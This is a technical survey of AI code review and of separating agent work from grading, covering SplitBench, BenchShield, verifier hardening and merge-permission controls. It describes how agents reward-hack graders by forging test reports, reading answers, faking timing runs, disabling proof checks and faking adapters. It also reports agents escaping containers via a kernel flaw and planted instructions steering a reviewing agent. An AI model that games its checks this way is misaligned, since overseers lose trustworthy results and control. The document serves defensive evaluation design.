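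On the 150 planted errors, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing vendors, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair (52.4% against 56.6% on the 145 errors where both could be compared). The scoring may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it matched keywords against a Korean answer key and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English.

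The published counts give an estimated correlation $r$ of about 0.31 for this pair. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Independent reviewers with those totals would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but these two missed 65 of the same errors. On the code alone, Claude had a slightly higher F1 score than GPT-5.4, 40.7% against 37.2%, even though it was reviewing its own work.

Which model writes and which reviews can matter more than whether they differ. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions without running them. The reviewer could keep or replace each program.

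| Writer | Without review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of Codex's programs fixed 26 and broke five, while Codex's review of Claude's programs fixed three and broke 13. Codex also improved its own programs substantially when it reviewed them, so a second review helped even when it came from the same vendor. No pair beat Claude working alone, which cost about half as much per task as having Claude review Codex. A reviewer that only reports problems can't break a working program directly, but its false alarms may lead the author to break one.

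In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) planted defects in eight files and tested a review pipeline that combines models from two vendors. The study compares versions of that pipeline with each other and with an outside tool, so it doesn't measure what the second vendor adds. Each version reviewed every file three times. A two-pass version found the defect in 22 of 24 reviews, and a single-pass version found it in 14. By a standard test, the probability of a gap at least this large would be $p=0.017$ if the two versions were equally good.

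That test treats the 24 reviews as independent, although they cover only eight defects. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, either all three reviews found the defect or none did, so the repeats added little information. When Kwon compared whole files instead, the p-value of 0.017 rose to 0.0625, and the p-value for the comparison with the outside tool rose from 0.019 to 0.109. No difference remained significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

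The corrected result doesn't show whether a second pass helps. Kwon estimates that a new study would need 12 to 25 files, since more repeats on the same eight wouldn't solve the problem. The second pass never lost a planted defect that the first had found. But the first passes of two versions found 15 and 20 defects with identical prompts, a larger difference than either second pass made.

Giving the second reviewer a fresh context is the better-supported first step, and it is cheap. Another vendor's model is worth adding if it reviews well on the kind of code the team writes. A team that replaces a strong reviewer with a weaker one for variety may well catch fewer defects.

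### Running the code

Running code can settle a question even when every model that reads the code agrees on the wrong answer. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch to Django, a Python web framework, that should make an option reject anything except true or false. The patch checks whether the value is in `(True, False)`. This looks right, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepts 1. A test that passes in 1 reveals the bug.

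Guo and colleagues asked six models, most of them older or smaller than GPT-5.4, to accept or reject patches that GPT-5.4 had written. In one condition, the reviewers saw an organised but unchecked summary of the changes, the requirements and possible omissions. In the other, they also saw the results of the benchmark's official tests. The table shows results for four of the six reviewers on 90 defective and 32 correct patches.

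| Reviewer | Defects caught, unchecked summary | Correct patches rejected | Defects caught, test results | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Without test results, no reviewer separated good patches from bad ones well, and the largest Qwen model caught fewer defects than the small Llama model. With test results, even the smallest reviewer was nearly perfect. This comparison overstates the benefit of test results, because the same official tests determined which patches counted as defective, so the reviewers only had to read the results correctly. Qwen 2.5 often misread them. Still, adding test results improved decisions far more consistently than using a larger reviewer did.

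In real use there are no official tests for a new change, so Guo and colleagues had a model generate some. They kept a generated test only if it failed on the old code because the requested behaviour was missing, and ran it on the patched code. Rejecting a patch when a test still failed was right 82% of the time, but accepting one when the test passed was right only 30% of the time. A single clear counterexample can make a test fail, while a pass covers only the behaviour the test checked.

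But the gap between 82% and 30% makes the tests look more informative than they were. If 30% of acceptances were right, then 70% of the patches that passed were defective, compared with 82% of those that failed. Most patches in this group were defective, whereas only 20% are in the earlier made-up pool. Tests with the same error rates would be much less reliable for rejecting patches in that pool, because at most about a third of the patches that failed would be defective.

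A failing generated test is therefore best treated as a claim to check. It supplies an input, the program's output and the expected output, which someone can compare with the specification.

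## Running the code in one place and judging it in another

Test results are good evidence only if the code under test didn't tamper with them, which is hard to guarantee. A judge can mark a multiple-choice answer by reading it, but it has to run a patch to find out whether it works, often inside the same program as the tests. While the patch runs, it can do anything that program can do, including changing the results the program reports.

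Houlamy and colleagues illustrate this with a task from DeepSWE. ABS is a small scripting language, and the agent has to extend its interpreter (the program that runs ABS scripts) so that `"abcdef"[::2]` takes every second letter and returns `"ace"`. The project's test gives this expression to the modified interpreter, compares the result with `"ace"`, and reports a pass or a failure. The interpreter runs in the same place as the expected answer and the code that reports the result, so an interpreter that can't do the slicing could still pass by reading the answer or changing the report.

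### Restored tests and a clean copy

The simplest defence is to put the original test files back before grading. This undoes deleted tests and altered expected values, but not changes to anything else the tests depend on, such as the download utility one agent replaced.

A judge can deal with replaced tools by moving the agent's changes into a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Background processes, cached results and altered programs then stay behind in the old one. In *BeyondSWE*, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) extract the agent's changes, apply them in a new container and, as a second defence, restore every test file before running the tests.

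The patch can still add new files, and some test runners automatically load certain files from the project. In SWE-bench, an added file of this kind can overwrite the reported outcome of every test without changing the original tests. The expected answers are also still in the container where the patch runs.

### A separate verifier

A stricter arrangement runs the tests in a separate environment, usually called a verifier, and copies only listed files into it. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent tasks, has offered this option since May 2026. The verifier has its own tools, which the agent can't alter. But it receives only the copied files, so it can't check a server that the agent left running.

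Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated how much this helps. They took 419 recorded episodes of reward hacking from 178 tasks and worked out which ones each of six isolation measures would have made impossible on its own. They sorted the weaknesses into kinds and counted the tasks that each measure would have protected. A separate verifier protected 82 to 95% of the exposed tasks in each of four kinds:

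- The agent sees protected material.
- The agent controls something that belongs to the judge.
- Undeclared material enters the grading.
- The score comes from an untrusted source.

Simpler measures achieved part of this. Hiding the verifier's files until grading began stopped most of the leaks of protected material, and making the task files read-only removed about a third of the cases where the agent controlled something belonging to the judge. Blocking the network removed only 2%, because the recorded exploits were mostly local. None of the six measures helped if the verifier treated a crash as a pass, or if the tests accepted work that didn't complete the task.

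In one recorded case, a patch defeated an isolated verifier. The agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. The verifier rebuilt the submitted project from scratch, as intended. But the project's source contained a setting that turned off the final check, so an invalid proof received full marks.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran new attacks, since replaying old exploits can't show what an agent would try next. They told Claude Opus 5 to pass 102 Terminal-Bench tasks without solving them, with three attempts at each. The resulting rates measure how well the grading resists an agent that is trying to cheat, not how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

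| Grading arrangement | Attacks that succeed, no extra help | With a list of published attacks | With the verifier's code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, shared container | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate verifier | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate verifier, then repairs | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Repairs without a separate verifier | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

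The separate verifier made published attacks much less useful and more than halved the success of an attacker without extra help, but it made almost no difference to an attacker who could read the verifier's code.

A weaker model made the repairs in the table by looking for exploits and then fixing them, in a loop of up to 15 rounds, at about $1.45 per task. After the repairs, at least one of three informed attacks still succeeded on 71.6% of the tasks. The last row suggests that repairs do little against informed attackers unless the verifier is already separate.

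The protection depends heavily on which files are copied to the verifier. In one task, the separate verifier at first received the whole project folder, so the agent's tests could replace the real ones. The loop fixed this by copying only the file that the agent was supposed to change. Informed attacks succeeded 86.6% of the time when Zeng and colleagues didn't let the loop revise the list of files, compared with 63.1% when they did.

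A list that is too short can make honest solutions fail. In another task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new, honest one because the list omitted a file that the new solution needed. Zeng and colleagues caught this by having an agent solve the task from scratch after each repair. When they removed all such checks on the repairs, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 91.2% to 71.2%.

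Tests of speed are especially hard to protect. KernelBench asks for faster versions of programs that run on graphics processors, so the verifier has to time the submitted code as it runs. One submission gave correct results when the verifier checked them but skipped the work when the verifier measured speed. Checking the result of every timed run didn't solve this, because all the runs used the same input and the code could return a stored result. The next repair used a new input for each run. After the repairs, informed attacks by Opus 5 still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts across 53 such tasks.

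### Keeping the answers and the verdict outside

Even with a separate verifier, the submitted code still runs where the judge computes the verdict. SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues published in November 2026, also separates running the code from computing the verdict. It treats the environment that runs the tests as if the submitted code had already taken it over.

SplitBench's threat model, which sets out what the attacker can do and what the defender trusts, assumes that the agent may know all the grading code and that its code can keep acting after the agent itself has stopped working. Only two things have to stay secret: the hidden data, such as expected answers and unreleased test inputs, and a random seed for tests that generate their own inputs. SplitBench trusts the container software, the benchmark's authors and its own components.

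From the known attacks, Houlamy and colleagues derive four security goals:

- The agent and the judge run in separate environments, and the agent's work crosses between them through one defined channel.
- Only the judge decides whether an attempt passes, even if the submitted code controls the environment where the tests run.
- One test case can't affect another.
- The agent can reach only the resources that the task allows.

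A component on the trusted side holds the expected answers and issues the verdict. Houlamy and colleagues call it the Oracle, but since it does more than state the right result, "trusted grader" describes it better. The ABS task goes through seven steps:

1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment. It can try out expressions there, but those runs don't count.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench compares the project with the original and records the files that changed. It leaves out test files and compiled files, so any changes to those stay behind.
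3. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a clean copy of the project and builds the interpreter.
4. The trusted grader sends a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, to a fresh environment with no network access. The list contains no answers. A small program called an adapter runs the new interpreter on each expression.
5. The adapter returns whatever came out, in this case `"ace"`, without judging whether it is right.
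6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the expected format and isn't too large.
7. The trusted grader compares `"ace"` with the answer in its hidden data and decides the verdict.

If the interpreter ignores the step and returns `"abcdef"`, the comparison fails. If the submitted code takes over the adapter and reports that every test passed, it still fails, because the grader checks a value for each expression. The code could forge the value, but it would have to produce `"ace"` for an expression that it receives only at step 4. With enough varied expressions, forging the values generally requires solving the task.

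SplitBench counts a crash, a timeout or an unreadable reply as a failure, whereas Wahi's prototype replaced missing ratings with a 3. If the container software fails, the attempt gets no verdict. SplitBench also stores the replies, so anyone with the hidden data can recompute a verdict later.

SplitBench keeps test cases apart by giving each one a new environment. A Terminal-Bench task shows why this is needed. The task asks for a program that works in both Python and C, and the original tests run the Python part first, in the same environment as the compiled C part. The Python part can therefore replace the C part with something that prints the expected answer.

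Some tasks don't require the judge to run anything. If an agent has to write the best move in a chess position to a file, the trusted grader can just read the file.

SplitBench depends on nothing escaping its containers. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to act outside a container and take control of the machine. A flaw like that would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up. The threat model also excludes misuse of an allowed service, such as reading a published solution on a website the task needs.

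### Converting existing tasks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, keeping the original instructions and tests, and succeeded with 180. Claude Opus 5.5 did the work. One agent wrote each conversion, and another looked for ways to break it until it had no more objections. At public prices, this cost a median of about $10 per task and took just under two hours.

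DeepSWE was much easier to convert than Terminal-Bench, with 112 of 113 tasks converted compared with 68 of 89. Fourteen of the 22 tasks that failed to convert did so because of SplitBench's design. Five needed special privileges or system folders, four set a speed target, three asked for a running process, and two put their results outside any folder that SplitBench could capture. The other eight failed for reasons such as size or a benchmark solution that didn't pass the benchmark's tests.

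Regression tests, which check that existing features still work, are an important exception in the conversions. A DeepSWE task can have thousands of them, and separating every answer from its test would take a lot of work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the trusted grader therefore accepts the original test runner's report on these tests, even though the submitted code can forge that report. The grader still compares values for the new feature, so a forged report alone can't pass a task. But a patch that adds the feature and breaks something else could hide the damage by forging the report.

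To check whether the conversions changed the verdicts, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then graded the same files with both SplitBench and the original grader. The verdicts matched in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 mismatches, the tests had crashed and the original grader counted them as passed. In another 12, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that didn't compile, which affected only the original grader. The last mismatch involved code whose result varied with timing.

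The 98.7% agreement rate leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower it only to 98.2%. SplitBench therefore gives nearly the same verdicts as the original graders when agents are trying to solve the task, and its benefit is in how it handles attempts to cheat.

### What informed attackers could still do

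Houlamy and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 attack every converted task twice, once with a description of SplitBench's design and once with the task's grading code as well. The model never had the hidden answers, and its own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

| Result | Knows the design | Also knows the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
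| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

No attack succeeded by exploiting a flaw in SplitBench itself. If the 168 informed attempts were independent, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.8% for such attacks. All 168 attempts came from one model, which had instructions not to escape its container or attack the network components.

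The 25% success rate for informed attacks is lower than the 63.1% success rate against Zeng and colleagues' repaired verifiers, but the two studies used different attackers and mostly different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of moving the answers outside.

Most of the successful attacks exploited weak tests. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so a file that lists every number below ten million passes. In a DeepSWE task, the program has to limit its memory use, and the tests rely partly on the program's own report of that use. Hiding the expected answers doesn't prevent this kind of self-certification within a test.

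These attacks exposed weak tests in 34 tasks. Of these, 29 were from Terminal-Bench, which is 43% of its converted tasks, compared with 4% for DeepSWE. Many of the weak tests check a single fixed output or look for certain text in a file. They remained despite careful review. According to *every benchmark is broken*, human reviewers spent an average of three hours on each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, and the benchmark's developers had an agent try to cheat on it.

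The three faked implementations exploited the adapter's need to load the submitted code to run it. In one task, the agent had to make a library reject text containing line breaks. It left the library unchanged and submitted code that replaced part of the adapter, so the adapter checked for line breaks and reported a rejection. The trusted grader received the right values and could not check whether they came from the library.

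The two conversion errors matter when choosing a second reviewer. In one, a comment in the chess task's grading code revealed the expected move. In the other, the conversion didn't grade the server the agent had to set up. The reviewing agent had raised objections to 173 of the 180 conversions, including security objections to 67, but it approved the two that contained these errors. The same model found both errors when its job was to get a pass without solving the task.

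### How other frameworks divide the work

Houlamy and colleagues compare SplitBench with seven existing arrangements. Inspect AI is UK AISI's evaluation framework, the Task Standard is METR's format for agent tasks, and SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

| Arrangement | Where the submitted code runs during grading | What can still mislead the judge |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | On the machine the agent used | Anything the agent left there |
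| Harbor, shared container (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | In the agent's container | Anything the agent left there |
| METR Task Standard | In the agent's container, with a separate user account for scoring | Measurements of files and processes the agent controls |
| Inspect AI | Usually in the agent's sandbox, with the scoring code outside | Altered tools and files in the sandbox |
| SWE-bench | In a fresh container | A test log that the patch can write to |
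| Harbor, separate verifier (DeepSWE v1.1) | In the verifier's container | Files the patch adds, and false test reports |
| Harbor with Rewardkit Worker | In the verifier's container, under a restricted account | Whatever the task's author chooses to trust |
| SplitBench | In a fresh environment for each test case | Right values produced by the wrong means |

Weak tests affect every row of the table. Inspect AI shows that putting the scoring code outside the sandbox isn't enough if its measurements come from inside. Houlamy and colleagues, who designed SplitBench, judge that only SplitBench is designed to prevent all three kinds of problem they define: false reports, interference between test cases, and replies crafted to attack the judge.

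The closest alternative is the Rewardkit Worker, which Harbor's developers proposed in October 2026. In the usual setup Harbor describes, Rewardkit, its package for writing graders, runs the tests in the task's container and writes the score to a file there. The Worker adds a restricted account for the submitted code, so the code no longer reports its own result.

The expected answers stay in the same container as the submitted code, protected by file permissions. Code that got around those permissions could read the answers, whereas SplitBench never puts them there. The Worker's test cases also share a container, and each task's author decides whether and how to use the Worker. A grader that trusts the submitted program's own success signal can still accept a false one. However, the Worker lets a team improve an existing verifier without redesigning it.

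Terminal-Bench has changed since version 2.0, so these results don't describe its current state. Terminal-Bench 3.0 put the agent and the verifier in separate containers, and the project has begun to adopt the Worker. According to Snorkel AI's *Data development*, version 4.1, from November 2026, keeps the previous version's 66 tasks but repairs their verifiers and hardens them against reward hacking. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 announcement reserves the middle part of the version number for verifier changes that require regrading, which suggests that the developers expect to keep making them.

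### From benchmarks to a merge pipeline

None of these studies tested a company's merge pipeline, so applying their results to one is an inference, but the simpler defences should carry over well. A pipeline can build each pull request in a fresh container, take the tests and their settings from the shared version of the project, and copy only the necessary files into the verifier. When requirements change, the pipeline also needs new tests that someone other than the agent has accepted.

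The team also has to decide what the submitted code may do while the tests run. UT Austin's slides on isolation recommend listing what the code may read, write, connect to and consume, and denying everything else. In their example, the code can read the submission and write to temporary storage, has no network access, and must finish within ten minutes.

Hiding the answers is harder to justify. The ABS conversion needed 560 lines of code to separate 12 existing tests from their answers. Many agents will attempt a benchmark task, so that work is reused, but a pull request usually happens only once, and the company would first have to write the hidden tests.

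A team can reduce this work by writing one adapter for a part of the system that rarely changes. In the payment example, the adapter could send purchases to a test copy of the shop. Each new case would then need only a few inputs and an expected answer. For example, two coffees bought five minutes apart should produce two charges, while one purchase resent after 15 minutes should produce one. The number of charges should come from a simulated payment service outside the container, because the patch could alter the shop's own records. SplitBench doesn't support outside records of this kind, so the team would have to build that part.

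Most behaviour in a company's software has no stored right answer. If a change isn't supposed to affect a feature, the team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs in separate containers and compare the results outside both. That would avoid relying on a test report that the patch can forge, as SplitBench does for most DeepSWE regression tests. But this comparison treats the old version's bugs as correct, and it can't determine what a new feature should do.

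This design works much better for replacing an AI reviewer. The team already has 200 stored changes with known labels. The reviewer only has to receive a change and return a verdict, so the labels never need to enter its environment. The same setup can test many later versions, within the limits on reusing a holdout. The extra work is easier to justify because a bad reviewer affects every later patch.

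For ordinary patches, the attack rates in these studies are a worst case, because the researchers told the agents to cheat and often gave them the grading code. Without such instructions, the best current models cheat in a small percentage of runs, so a team that already uses a separate verifier would probably gain more from stronger tests than from moving every answer out of the container.

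## Who may edit, approve and merge

A separate verifier doesn't protect the code if the agent can edit the settings that start it or merge a change without waiting for the verifier's result, so the pipeline also has to limit what each participant can do.

### Separation of duty

Computer security researchers dealt with this problem long before coding agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, including least privilege and separation of privilege. Least privilege gives each user and program only the access its job requires. Separation of privilege requires two keys for a sensitive action, just as a safe deposit box needs both the bank's key and the customer's. If different people hold the keys, one person's mistake or dishonesty isn't enough to open the box.

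Clark and Wilson (1987) took a similar rule from accounting in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. In a company that separates duties, one employee authorises a purchase, another records the delivery, and a third authorises the payment. An employee who orders goods from an invented supplier then needs a colleague to record a delivery that never arrived. Their basic rule is that anyone who creates or certifies a procedure for changing data may not run it on real data. The equivalent in a merge pipeline is that whoever writes a change may not also approve it and put it into use.

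Separate permissions work well for people because they usually have to conspire to get around them. But two sessions of the same model can make the same mistake without any contact. Separate permissions can stop an agent from forcing a bad change through, but the reviewer may still approve one if it misreads the change in the same way.

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying critical systems, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Sion and April adapt all three to agents.

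| Independence | Between teams of people | Between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The verifiers work out the problem for themselves | The verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation or reasoning, and may use another model |
| Managerial | The developers' managers don't direct the verification | The builder's process can't start, configure or stop the verifier |
| Financial | The developers don't control the verifiers' budget | The verifier's objective doesn't depend on the builder's success |

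They then set out five principles for dividing the work:

1. **No self-certification.** The builder's own output, including its tests, never counts as evidence on its own.
2. **Information asymmetry.** The builder receives counterexamples that it can reproduce, but never the verifier's tests.
3. **Specification before code.** The verifier writes and freezes its first tests before it sees the program.
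4. **Verify, do not repair.** The verifier demonstrates defects and leaves the fixes to the builder.
5. **Explicit residual uncertainty.** The verifier reports what it couldn't check for each requirement, and a human decides on the release.

The fourth principle bars the reviewer from fixing bugs, because a verifier that repairs code becomes a second builder with a builder's incentives, and nobody independent has checked its fix. This may seem wasteful, since a reviewer that understands a bug could often fix it immediately. In the payment case, the reviewer would report that two purchases five minutes apart produced only one charge. The agent would then change the patch, and the reviewer would test the new version.

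Sion and April's experiment supports using a separate verifier but doesn't test all five principles. None of their verifiers repaired code, so it can't show whether forbidding repairs helps, and no human made a release decision in the experiment.

### Dividing the permissions

The table below applies these ideas to an ordinary merge pipeline. The test owner is whoever has authority over the expected results, and the human is someone other than the person who gave the agent its task.

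| Role | Read | Edit | Run | Approve | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author agent | The task, the code and the visible tests | Code on its own branch, and proposed tests | Visible tests in its own sandbox | Nothing | No |
| Reviewer | The exact change, the specification and the test results | Only its own findings and tests | Its own tests, in a separate environment | The change it examined, where policy allows | No |
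| Test owner | The change and every test, including the holdout | Tests, expected results and test settings | Every test | Changes to tests | No |
| Gate | The policy, results and approvals | Only the decision log | The required checks | Nothing; it counts approvals | Yes, once the policy is satisfied |
| Human | Everything | Requirements and policy, with a second person's approval | Anything | Changes the policy reserves for people | Only through the gate |

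A small team can combine some of these roles. For example, the test owner can also be the human who gives final approval. The author can't take either role, because it would then decide whether its own change meets the requirement.

The code's author needs a way to object to the verifier's findings. Sion and April let their builder reject a counterexample that contradicted the specification. One builder correctly rejected tests that had crashed because of a bug in Sion and April's test software, and left its program unchanged. Objections like this should go to a person, since an author that could overrule the verifier would be approving its own work.

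The human has a separate row partly because colleagues who sign off on a change can be questioned about it and may face consequences. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility to someone. Dykstra also points out that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer its judgment. A reviewing agent reads the author's code and comments, which may contain instructions aimed at it.

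Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes an Anthropic product in which one agent reviews changes and another fixes failing checks and responds to review comments. The fixing agent can't approve or merge. A third agent approves changes if a policy written by the team allows it. Developers can also use a single command to have Claude open a pull request, review it and address the feedback. The developer's permissions and the repository's rules determine whether Claude can then merge, so those rules have to enforce the separation.

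### Controls in the repository

A rule against authors approving their own changes works only if the platform can tell who the author is. If an agent uses a developer's login, it can do whatever that developer can, including approving other people's changes. The agent and the reviewer therefore need separate accounts, each with its own credentials and limited permissions.

The person who requested a change also shares the author's understanding of it. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for a pull request doesn't count, so someone else has to approve it. SLSA, an industry framework for software supply chain security, has a similar rule at the highest level of its source code requirements, where two trusted people must agree to each change.

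In August 2026, GitHub (2026) let Copilot automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Copilot's reviews can now count toward the required number of approvals, so a team that enables this should check whether they also count on pull requests Copilot opened.

A GitHub repository can assign owners to particular files and folders and require an owner's approval for changes to them. The protected files should include everything the verdict depends on, such as the tests, their settings, the scoring code and the AI reviewer's instructions. They should also include the list of owners, or an agent could remove the test owner in one change and edit the tests in the next.

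GitHub's automation normally runs the workflow file, which lists the checks, as it appears in the pull request. A patch that edits this file can therefore skip a test or report success without running it. A safer gate reads its settings from a shared branch that the author can't change without approval. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that does this for approval policies. It reads the policy from the default branch and applies the strictest rule that matches the change, so a pull request can't relax its own policy.

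The trusted workflow still shouldn't run the submitted code with its own credentials. Workflows may have access to passwords and repository permissions, so by default GitHub requires human approval before running them on changes from Copilot's coding agent.

**Approval of an exact commit.** If an approval survives later edits, the author can get a harmless version approved and then add unreviewed code. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes an attacker who inserts dangerous code just before the merge. Cancelling approvals after each edit prevents this, but it isn't enough if the reviewer makes the last edit and then approves it. For that case, GitHub has a setting that, according to Minder's *Branch Protection Rules*, requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it.

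The author also shouldn't be able to remove a reviewer's objection. Since July 2026, GitHub's rulesets, its current system for protecting branches, have let repository owners choose which people, teams and apps may dismiss a review, according to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026).

A reviewing agent needs permission to read the code and post findings, but not to push edits. Giving it credentials that don't allow edits is a stronger safeguard than instructing it not to make them. If it needs to run its own tests, it can do so on a copy of the code.

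The gate should record which version it judged, under which policy, and who approved it, in logs that the code's author can't write to. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make changes to such records detectable. The system stores documents that AI agents rely on, which could include a reviewer's rubric. Each new version gets a cryptographic fingerprint based on its content, author, time and position, and the fingerprints form a chain that breaks if someone alters an old entry. This detects tampering but doesn't prevent it, and someone who can rewrite the whole history can also recompute every fingerprint. The gate therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the code's author can't reach it.

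These controls can all be active and still leave a gap between them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Approvals lists several ways a change can merge without anyone but its author looking at it:

- The team never made the approval check mandatory in GitHub, so it reports a result but blocks nothing.
- The policy requires one person, and the author counts as that person.
- The policy requires nobody, and a bot wrote the change.
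- GitHub requires one approval and accepts Claude's.

A policy can also let Claude approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because allowing approval doesn't start a review. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the tool in a mode that only reports what it would decide. During that period, a team can submit changes of each kind in the list and see which would be approved.

### LoopSkill and the exact artifact

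LoopSkill, a control system for coding agents, makes sure that a review applies to the right version of the code. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent returns a patch after a retry has created a second task. The reviewer then comments on a file with the same name but from a different version, which would look like an ordinary review in a chat log.

When the authoring agent finishes, LoopSkill's software captures the complete patch and computes its digest, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the patch changes. The reviewer gets that exact patch under a separate assignment and can inspect it and give a decision, but can't edit it. The reviewer's report has to match the patch, the assignment and the current state of the task. A component called the State Gateway checks these matches, but not whether the patch is correct, and is the only component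 that can update the official record.

The researchers compared LoopSkill with simpler arrangements on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Each arrangement had 30 minutes per task. The researchers then used hidden tests to grade the patches, whether or not the agents had completed the approval process.

| Arrangement | Correct patches |
|---|---|
| One coding agent | 14 of 20 |
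| Coding agent and separate reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

LoopSkill didn't complete its approval process in any of the 19 scored runs, so even its seven correct patches would have been stuck without approval. The experiment therefore can't show how well the process separates good patches from bad ones. It is less certain that LoopSkill produces fewer correct patches than the simpler reviewer. Of the 18 tasks scored for both, four were solved only with the simpler reviewer and none only with LoopSkill, a difference that could be chance ($p=0.125$). The researchers also cut the study short after seeing interim results.

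Most of the failures were clerical. In eight runs, the report or its reference to the patch didn't meet the required format, and in six the process failed while setting up tasks and their identities. The agents had to copy long identifiers and choose between several kinds of digest. Zhao and colleagues recommend having ordinary software fill in these values. GitHub already attaches each review to a commit automatically, so tying an approval to an exact version doesn't have to take this much work.

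### PROCTOR's separate roles

Wahi's PROCTOR applies the same idea to an agent's instructions. It divides the work of improving a prompt among four roles:

- The Critic reads failed training cases and diagnoses the cause. It may not suggest new wording, so it can't invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it already prefers.
- The Optimizer drafts an edit based on the diagnosis. It can't run tests or apply the edit.
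- The Teacher grades the draft against a rubric, but can't write or apply anything.
- The Orchestrator runs the tests, manages the files and applies edits that pass the checks.

None of the first three has tools or can see the file system, so the Optimizer can't open the answer key. This is a much stronger safeguard than telling it not to look. If the team in the reviewer example used PROCTOR, the Optimizer could propose a prompt that flags fewer changes, but it couldn't relabel the 200 stored changes to make that prompt look better.

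Wahi deliberately gave the Orchestrator far more power than the other roles so that every consequential action passes through one place where fixed checks apply. But a faulty Orchestrator could change both the prompt and the prompt's recorded score, and none of the other roles could see or stop it. The files and credentials therefore need protection from the Orchestrator too. For example, it could have read-only access to the original labels.

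The Teacher's independence also weakens over repeated attempts. When the Teacher rejects a draft, the Optimizer can revise it up to three times, with the earlier objections in its memory. A draft accepted on the last attempt may be better, or may only suit this Teacher. Separate permissions don't prevent the second outcome, because the feedback shows the Optimizer what the Teacher accepts.

PROCTOR's rules were also inconsistent. The shared instructions allowed up to four edits and three examples per attempt, but the automatic checks rejected anything over two edits or one example, so an Optimizer could follow its instructions and still fail. This wasted attempts without promoting anything bad, but it shows why the author should see the same limits that the gate enforces.

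### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Anthropic's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a much larger system in everyday use. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. After that, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate pass looks for security problems. An open finding from either the bug review or the security review blocks the merge.

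A classifier then decides how many people have to approve. The Japanese technology site @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* summarises the levels.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
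| High | The riskiest code and a few special cases | Two |

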